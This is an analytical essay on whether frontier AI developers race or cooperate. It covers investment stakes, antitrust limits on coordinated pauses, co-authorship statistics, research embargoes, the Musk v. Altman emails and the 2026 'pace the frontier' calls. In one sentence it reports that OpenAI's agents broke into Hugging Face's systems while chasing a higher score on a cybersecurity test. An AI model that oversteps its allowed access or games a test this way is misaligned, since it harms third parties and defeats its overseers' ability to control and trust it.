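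Investment connects the frontier developers more closely than research does. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27% of its for-profit company after a restructuring in October 2025. By the end of 2024, Amazon had pledged $8 billion to Anthropic, with part to be paid later, and Google has also invested billions in Anthropic. Each investor also sells computing power to the company it invested in.

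Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it cloud computing, but neither arrangement requires Google's researchers to work with Anthropic's or to show them anything. The two companies also compete for customers and staff. Google's Gemini competes with Claude, and Anthropic was the most common destination in Zeki's data for researchers and engineers leaving Google DeepMind.

Investments can still change the incentives to race. Suppose the prize is purely commercial and the winner takes all of it. A company with no stake in its rival gets nothing if the rival wins, so its enmity is 1. If it owns 27% of the rival, it gets 27% of the prize when the rival wins, so its enmity falls to 0.73 and it has somewhat less reason to cut corners. The rival has no matching stake, so its incentives don't change. Owning a stake also wouldn't reassure leaders who care mainly about who controls AGI rather than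 who profits from it.

Under the terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI and kept rights to use its models and, for a limited time, the confidential methods used to develop them. This is the clearest known case of one frontier developer giving another access to unpublished methods.

However, Microsoft obtained the access as part of a commercial deal, and its rights to confidential research methods were due to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The sharing would thus end once OpenAI had won a race for AGI. The same terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The deal is closer to collaboration than Google's stake in Anthropic is, but it is weak evidence of how either company would treat a competitor that hadn't paid.

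### What competition law allows

Competitors that want to cooperate have to consider antitrust law, which exists to stop them from conspiring against their customers. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They normally condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

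An agreement to slow AI development could count as restricting output. Felstead examines coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and all would resume only after taking adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

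| Version | Why the companies pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They have promised each other to do so | Considerable, because courts could condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised a common auditor to stop when any company's model fails | Uncertain, though there is an argument for applying the rule of reason |
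| Legal requirement | The government orders them to | None |

This is a problem for companies in the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. A contract could create that trust but carries the most legal risk. A voluntary pause is legally safe but gives a company no assurance that its competitors will pause too.

OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting a competitor would require the competitor's consent and might therefore be an illegal agreement.

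Carrying out the promise would be very strong evidence against a race, since OpenAI would be giving up its own chance of winning. But the charter doesn't specify which projects qualify or exactly when they are close enough to building AGI. There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the promise.

Felstead thinks most other safety cooperation, such as companies testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research, is unlikely to raise serious legal concerns. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be riskier. Companies may still avoid lawful cooperation because investigations are expensive and both the government and private parties can sue.

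The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The accusation doesn't prove that they made such an agreement, but it shows that agreements of this kind carry a real legal risk.

The companies disagree about whether they need a government waiver to coordinate on safety. Amodei proposed a limited one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the three companies didn't need one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks for weeks*. On Felstead's analysis, Lehane is probably right about shared tests, but Amodei has good reason to worry about an agreement on pace.

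The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord's clause on regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. Such a waiver would be fragile. Felstead warns that even formal guidance from the antitrust agencies wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind a later administration, and a voluntary accord is unlikely to offer more protection.

He proposes several firmer remedies. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and lets companies limit the damages they might owe. Another law could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks from antitrust law, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats. The antitrust agencies could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors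 that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.

Companies can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue, a procedure known as business review. In 2025, Felstead found no legal barrier to this and suggested that laboratories hadn't tried it because they feared a noncommittal answer. That is plausible, but a company that badly wanted a joint pause might have asked anyway.

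### Whether cooperation reaches the methods that matter

None of these examples shows a leading developer freely giving a direct competitor unpublished methods for making models more capable. OpenAI and DeepMind published their 2017 technique before its commercial value was clear, and Microsoft paid for access to OpenAI's methods. Other cooperation has mostly concerned safety, standards and policy, where rivals have selfish reasons to help each other.

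Competition law doesn't fully explain this pattern. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers experiments, engineering techniques and prototype testing, whether or not they concern safety. The law therefore treats joint research that would speed up AI more favorably than a joint agreement to slow it down. A research venture among all the leading companies might well fail the rule of reason, because it would leave few independent competitors. A narrower project between two of them would have a better chance of passing, but no such project between any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is publicly known. Commercial secrecy is a simpler explanation, and companies keep secrets from their rivals whether or not they are in a race.

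Antitrust law matters more for interpreting the lack of a binding agreement to pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the law 30% of collaborative fields would make such an agreement, compared with 2% of racing fields. Finding no agreement would multiply the odds that the field is collaborative by 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71. If the law cut the two figures to 5% and 1%, the multiplier would be 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, so finding no agreement would barely change the odds.

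Legal risk also gives companies a reason not to disclose any understanding they have about the pace of development. The public record could therefore understate this kind of cooperation, while companies readily publicize their cooperation on safety.

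## Co-authorship, conferences, citations and secrecy

A joint paper, such as the one OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, shows that two companies worked together once. To find out how common such collaboration is, researchers combine thousands of papers into networks.

### Building a network from papers

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. The usual method, which *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) follows, is to link every pair of authors on a paper and then add up the links that recur across papers. A paper with k authors therefore creates k × (k − 1) ÷ 2 links.

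The 2017 paper had three authors from each company, so it creates 15 links, nine of which run between OpenAI and DeepMind. To map companies rather than people, we would merge each company's researchers into one point and the nine links into one thicker line. *Co-Authorship Networks in the Digital Library Research Community* mapped countries this way for one small field. Of the 3,401 pairs of co-authors at the field's conferences from 1994 to 2003, only about 7% were from different countries.

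In a citation network, an arrow runs from each paper to every earlier paper it cites, so two companies can be closely connected even if their staff have never met.

Researchers summarize these networks with a few measures. Density is the share of possible pairs that are linked. Clustering measures how often two people who share a co-author have also written together. The cross-organization share is the proportion of papers, or of links, that connect different organizations.

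Network density depends heavily on the size of the field. The table compares the digital library network with one that *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) built from AI papers.

| Network | Authors | Links | Average co-authors | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital libraries, 1994–2003 | 1,567 | 3,401 | 4.3 | 0.28% |
| AI, 1998–2017 | 17,316 | 31,476 | 3.6 | 0.02% |

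Digital library researchers had only slightly more co-authors each, but their co-authorship network was about 13 times as dense because it was much smaller. The AGI Society's conference is also small, so its network would look dense compared with that of the rest of AI even if its researchers were no more collaborative.

Density also falls as a field grows. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading AI conferences, the number of researchers began to climb in 2015 and the number of authors peaked in 2023. That growth would have lowered density even if nobody had stopped working together.

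Clustering has a different weakness. Any paper with three authors forms a complete triangle, so a field in which everyone wrote one paper with two colleagues would have perfect clustering but no co-authorship between teams.

The cross-organization share is the most useful of these figures for studying relations between laboratories. But a share of, say, 10% means little unless we know what share to expect by chance.

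### Comparing joint papers with chance

Suppose that three laboratories employ 50%, 30% and 20% of a field's authors and publish 200 papers, each with two authors. (All these numbers are invented.) If authors paired up at random, the chance that both came from the same laboratory would be

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

We would therefore expect 62% of the papers, or 124, to have co-authors from two laboratories. If we found only 31, the ratio of observed to expected papers would be 0.25.

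The ratio also depends on team size. If each paper had four authors, the chance that all four came from the same laboratory would be about 7%, so we would expect about 186 joint papers. The ratio for the same 31 papers would then be 0.17.

People mostly write with colleagues who share their office, manager and computers, even at universities that have good relations with each other, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that the laboratories are rivals. If three universities of similar sizes also had a ratio of 0.25, the laboratories' figure would not be evidence of competition.

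Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used this method to study relations between universities and companies. They collected about 127,000 AI papers that researchers had posted online from 2021 to 2025, before or without formal publication. A language model then sorted the papers by the authors' employers. If academics make up a share a of all authors and company researchers a share b, the chance that a random team of k people includes both is

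1 − aᵏ − bᵏ.

In most months, there were between 0.23 and 0.37 times as many mixed papers as expected by chance. Many papers didn't clearly identify the authors' employers. When Maganur and Kejriwal estimated the missing information from samples they had checked by hand, the range rose to between 0.33 and 0.47.

They suggest that the cost of computing power may be keeping academics out of the most important projects. That may be true, but the ratio showed no sustained trend over the five years, even though ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and monthly output roughly quadrupled. If fiercer competition had been driving companies away from academic partners, we would expect the ratio to have fallen. Their adjusted figures also imply that companies were involved in about 36% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025.

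These data can't show how much companies collaborate with each other, because a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Google would count as industry-only, just like one written entirely by Google researchers.

### Papers that join companies

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) came closer to measuring ties between companies. Working mainly at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, they collected 66,175 papers from 25 leading companies, dating from 2010 to June 2023. Only 3.6% had authors from more than one of the companies.

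If company researchers had chosen partners at random across the industry, the figure would be much higher. Microsoft, the largest contributor, had about 22% of the papers, so at least three-quarters of two-author papers would have had authors from different companies. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the actual and random figures, because many of the papers probably had a single company author who worked with academics.

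On the other hand, Cottier and colleagues treated DeepMind and the rest of Google as separate companies, so some of the 3.6% may be collaborations within Google.

The figure is also weak evidence about frontier developers. OpenAI had 163 papers in the dataset, about 0.25% of the total, and Anthropic was too new to include in the publication figures. Cottier and colleagues mainly compared companies' influence, and mention the 3.6% only to explain why their way of crediting joint papers hardly affected the results. They don't say whether the figure rose or fell over the 13 years.

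Other studies of company research have similar limits. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google researchers had written nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers, while the median among 160 smaller contributors was two papers. An industry-wide average therefore mostly describes a few very large companies.

Like Maganur and Kejriwal, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) studied ties between companies and universities. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* covers papers from two major conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Yamauchi and Katsurai worked from the papers themselves because publication databases leave out articles and authors' details.

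A search found no network study of the AGI Society's conference or journal. Such a study would be useful because the 2020 survey of AGI projects left out joint papers, which are probably the best record of whether the small academic projects work together. It could show, for instance, how often members of the NARS and OpenCog teams write papers together. It would show much less about companies such as OpenAI, which publish most of their research elsewhere.

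### What a link can mean

A citation shows that somebody used or discussed a piece of work. Cottier and colleagues examined the methods behind the ten largest publicly documented language models. Methods from Google appeared most often, and those from OpenAI appeared about a third as often. Google's competitors therefore relied heavily on its research without needing its cooperation.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship rather than citations partly for this reason, and argues that writing together is the most direct sign of collaboration. It maps 4,564 AI safety and ethics researchers, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

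Citation counts also vary with the database. Cottier and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, counted about 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex, the database they used. For OpenAI's papers, it counted 4.2 times as many. A map of who relies on whom could therefore change considerably with a different database.

Co-authorship counts can overstate collaboration, because a paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 links between pairs of authors, as many as 1,225 two-author papers. Statements of shared concern about AI often have long author lists, so a single one could make rival companies look closely connected. Researchers can avoid this by counting each paper once for each pair of companies, however many people signed it.

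Job changes can create links in co-authorship data between companies that never worked together. The original paper on AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, listed no company affiliations. OpenAlex lists a 2017 reprint, and by then one of the authors, Ilya Sutskever, had joined OpenAI. OpenAlex also swapped two affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and his co-author Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI.

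Cottier and colleagues noticed the error and removed the paper. Otherwise, a network built from their data would have shown Google and OpenAI collaborating on one of the most cited papers in AI. The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind could cause a similar mistake. Three of its six authors later worked at Anthropic, so a network based on authors' current employers would link Anthropic to research published before the company existed.

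Attending the same conference is weaker evidence of collaboration than writing a paper together. Companies go to the main machine-learning conferences partly to recruit, and a Google researcher may be there to hire somebody from OpenAI. Bostrom points out that researchers prefer employers who let them speak at conferences, so even a secretive company has a reason to send people. Google DeepMind researchers are on the speaker list for the AGI Society's 2026 conference, which shows that the two communities are in contact, but speakers can give talks without sharing unpublished work.

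### The study that is missing

A search also found no network study of today's frontier developers. Such a study could start with every paper since 2018 by staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. It should take each author's employer from the paper itself and treat DeepMind as part of Google.

A study of co-authorship should sort papers by subject, because rivals have selfish reasons to cooperate on safety. For each subject and year, it could compare the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance. It would also need a comparison group, such as universities with similar numbers of authors or competing drug companies.

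If joint papers on making models more capable became rarer after ChatGPT appeared, while joint papers on safety did not, that would suggest companies had begun to guard their methods but were still willing to cooperate on reducing risks. If neither changed, and both were about as common as joint papers between universities, the case for intense rivalry would be weaker.

The researchers should report the total number of papers as well as the proportion that companies wrote together. If every company cut its publications by 90%, the proportion of joint papers could stay the same even though the companies shared far less with each other.

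### Research that companies hold back

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to a summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo. Nolan adds that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

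Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. DeepSeek took less than six months to follow OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model.

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. The rules may have led some staff to leave. Researchers at Zeki Data told Nolan that the restrictions might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. But DeepMind was also shifting toward products at the time, so it's hard to say how many people left because of the rules.

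The policy fits rivalry well, although some of the withheld work is harder to explain that way. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research showing weaker performance by Google's models and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Almost any company might hide a weakness in its own product. A company trying to beat OpenAI would have reason to publicize OpenAI's weaknesses, though it might keep quiet to avoid OpenAI doing the same.

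Companies also leave important details out of the reports they publish with their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used for training. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how customers use their models and the effects of that use.

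Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several harder to satisfy. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14. In 2024, every company on the index supplied its own report, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

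Still, every frontier developer scored in both years did worse in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

But a low score is poor evidence of a race to AGI. Midjourney, which makes image generators, also scored 14, while IBM, which has many competitors, scored 95. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were more transparent than the rest, so a company's transparency may depend as much on its customers as on its rivals.

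Companies also have legal reasons to be vague about training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A developer that fears a similar lawsuit would have reason to keep quiet about its data even if it had no competitors.

### Releasing a model's weights

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count open-weight models as evidence against a race, but a company can publish a model's weights without saying much about how it built the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the transparency index, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released their weights, averaged 81.

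A competitor that downloads an open-weight model can study, run and adapt it, but doesn't get the training data or learn which experiments failed. That information might be more useful than the weights to a company trying to build a better model.

A company that is well behind its competitors loses little by releasing its model's weights, so we would expect such releases in a race as well as in a collaborative field. If the leading company released the weights of its best model, that would be much stronger evidence against a race.

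The leading company's refusal to release its model weights is weaker evidence of competition. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so even a company with no interest in winning might withhold a dangerous model.

### Rivalry, misuse or both

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods from its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety.

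The two motives for secrecy should lead to somewhat different behaviour. A company worried about misuse would hide dangerous details from the public but might share them with careful competitors, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do with jailbreaks. If it were worried about competition, it would hide its best methods mainly from its rivals.

DeepMind's embargo looks more like the second case. The former DeepMind researchers talked about competitors, and a method that helps people do harm will usually still be dangerous six months later but will have lost much of its commercial value. A delay can still improve safety if the company uses the time to prepare defences, just as security researchers wait for a software maker to fix a flaw before they describe it.

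A dispute over outside evaluators also points to rivalry. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent reviewers inside their companies publish their main findings freely. A month later, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the reviewers could make public (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers might carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two laboratories at once.

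Such a ban would make it harder for the laboratories to share an auditor, one of the arrangements Felstead considered for a coordinated pause. An evaluation firm could still send separate teams to different companies, but nobody on those teams could compare their findings first-hand.

Both companies told Reuters that the controls were limited. Anthropic said reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts.

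RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, an account of the Reuters report, notes that trade secrets and information about risks often overlap. An evaluator who explains how a model learned to evade its safeguards may also have to explain how the company trained it. Rivalry can therefore limit what the public learns about safety even when a company does not want to hide the danger.

Fear of harm is also a motive for secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report in November that staff at both companies thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Their concern could explain why a company keeps a model from customers, but not why it embargoes papers that would help competitors.

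The same month, OpenAI published figures it could have kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the perplexity of successive OpenAI models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

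Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI disclosed figures that laboratories usually guard as trade secrets. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that nobody will pass without adequate safeguards.

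Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought that the disclosure put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. That makes it better evidence of cooperation than most joint statements. But OpenAI revealed only its progress, not its methods. A company that believes it is ahead would also benefit from a limit that stops others from catching up.

Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other laboratories. Even if Google and Anthropic published theirs, the numbers might be hard to compare, because each company trains its models on different data and breaks text into different units.

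## What project leaders and staff say, in public and in private

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company keeps a method secret because it fears its rivals or because it fears misuse. The leaders of AGI projects know their own reasons but may not state them honestly. Talk of a race can attract money and discourage regulation, while talk of cooperation can improve a company's reputation. Their public statements are more useful when we can compare them with what they wrote to each other in private.

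The largest collection of such private messages comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which Musk backed its fundraising, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported, and court filings later made many more public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines both sets. Most of the messages date from 2015 to 2019.

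### DeepMind as the rival to beat

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In June, Altman wrote that the proposed laboratory's mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

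Musk was blunter in February 2016, when he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world. "If they win, it will be really bad news," he added, because of what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He expected the prize for winning to be great power, and he felt strong enmity toward DeepMind because he thought it would use that power badly.

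On 20 September 2017, two other founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Demis Hassabis, who led the competing lab DeepMind, could create one. But they also feared that Musk, with whom they were negotiating over a for-profit company, could become a dictator. They told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

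In the same year, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper on learning from human preferences, even as OpenAI's leaders worried that DeepMind's head might rule the world. The 2020 survey was therefore wrong to treat such ties as a sign that the projects weren't competing.

The emails contain less evidence of how DeepMind saw OpenAI. On 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's public announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole staff. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In January 2018, Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body meant to bring companies and others together on responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Both claims are secondhand, but Brockman's does show that one of OpenAI's leaders saw a cooperative body as a competitor's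 publicity move.

### Public reasons and private ones

OpenAI presented itself in 2015 as a nonprofit that would spread AI technology as widely as possible. While drafting the announcement, Brockman told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that collaborated widely and talked about a win for humanity rather than for any one company. He also thought this was the best way to make it a leading research institution. Musk wrote two weeks later that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

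Sutskever explained OpenAI's openness in similar terms. In January 2016, Musk forwarded him an argument that publishing everything could help somebody careless build an unsafe AI. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

Two months later, a fact checker from the magazine Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed answering that OpenAI currently thought this was best for the world but might later hold back dangerous technology. The answer described the policy accurately but left out recruitment. OpenAI's early openness was partly a way of competing with Google for staff, so it is weaker evidence of collaboration than it looked at the time.

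By 2018, competition with Google had become an argument for secrecy. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that a lab that could not match Google's spending might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

The emails also contain private statements of restraint. On 31 January 2018, Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and demanded "immediate and dramatic action". Brockman replied the same day with a plan for rapid growth, but also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race" and called this outlook "better red than dead", reversing the Cold War slogan. In the Armstrong model, this outlook would mean an enmity below 1.

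Brockman put these remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that OpenAI needed to communicate this outlook. He may well have believed them, but he also thought that saying so would help OpenAI.

### Who chose the emails, and who received them

The emails in the archive are good evidence that the people writing them believed there was a prize to win, but not that they sacrificed safety to win it. None describes anyone cutting a safety test short to beat DeepMind. There was also little to test, since in July 2017 OpenAI's 55 employees were mostly training systems to play a computer game and control a robot hand.

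OpenAI gave up its purely nonprofit structure to keep pace with its rivals. Sutskever wrote that it needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and should secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In December 2018, Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant beside Google and DeepMind at 0% unless it raised billions of dollars a year. Three months later, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company to raise money on that scale.

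Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to release some emails and not others. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and OpenAI wanted to show that he had known it would need investors. Emails about Google's lead helped OpenAI's case because they explained why a charity needed so much money. According to the archive's labels, Brockman's email rejecting a race to the wire was among those OpenAI published itself. Musk's remark about getting whipped and Altman's about Google came out in court.

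More documents came out gradually during the 2026 trial, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In one exhibit described by The Verge (2026), Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind". This agrees with what he had told OpenAI's founders.

Private messages can also be sales pitches. Musk was OpenAI's most prominent donor and was worried about DeepMind, so anyone asking him for money had reason to stress the threat. The archive is also incomplete. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he would rather not put either in an email. The archive might therefore overstate how much the founders thought about DeepMind and omit whatever they were most careful to hide.

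### Promises to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter to assist a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival because, it said, it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

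Altman had sent Musk a draft a week before, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. OpenAI went further in a draft announcement from March 2019, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid such a race, even if its investors got nothing.

OpenAI decides for itself whether the trigger has been met, by judging whether the other project is safety-conscious, has a better-than-even chance of success, and is likely to get there first. Suppose OpenAI gave a careful rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 60%. The rival would meet the better-than-even condition, but OpenAI could say that it was ahead and carry on. The promise is therefore least useful in a close contest, when the race models predict the greatest danger. It also depends on OpenAI trusting the rival. Seven months before the charter came out, two of OpenAI's founders had thought DeepMind's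 leader might create a dictatorship, so they were unlikely to consider DeepMind value-aligned.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out OpenAI's guiding ideas in April 2026 without mentioning the promise. He expected only periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

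But Altman didn't say he was withdrawing the charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change. The clause has had no known use in eight years, and Altman now leaves it out of the company's principles, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat a rival today.

Altman still seems to think that AGI looks like a great prize to the people building it. Desmarais quotes a post from the same month on Altman's blog, which says that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". Altman proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

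In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to make pausing development depend on its lead over competitors. A company with a long lead can pause and still be first, as Bostrom pointed out, so the condition makes sense for a company that thinks it matters who wins. It also means Anthropic is least likely to pause when a rival is close.

OpenAI's promise applies when OpenAI is behind, and Anthropic's policy is most open to a pause when Anthropic is ahead. Both companies might hold back if Anthropic had a long lead and OpenAI trusted it, but neither document would require them to if they were level.

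Anthropic also pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. A company in a coordination game might offer this pledge in good faith, but a company that expected a refusal and wanted the credit might offer it too.

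### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman then said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

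In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of his company and other frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

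The letter is the broadest statement by insiders that competition keeps their employers from being cautious. However, the signers were self-selected, and even if all of them were among the 20,900 researchers and engineers Zeki Data tracked, they would make up only about 6% of that group. Other employees may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the signers describe something closer to a coordination game. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that developers had to coordinate "to survive". A developer who thinks the danger is that great has little to gain from racing ahead alone.

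Dario Amodei took up the letter's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also warned that commercial incentives could lead to "a race to the bottom", as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarizes Amodei's plan. Every frontier developer would first admit outside evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law, and the United States would try to reach agreements with China. Amodei was offering restraint to his most direct competitors, but he also wanted to widen the American lead over China, whose victory he would mind more, through measures such as controls on chip exports.

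Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path but the details needed work, and he promoted his own proposal for a standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected these replies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive, and reportedly helped block a plan for federal oversight that month.

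Leaders can agree in public without committing to much. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan. Public statements can also be poor predictors of what leaders do. In 2023, Musk both signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and started xAI.

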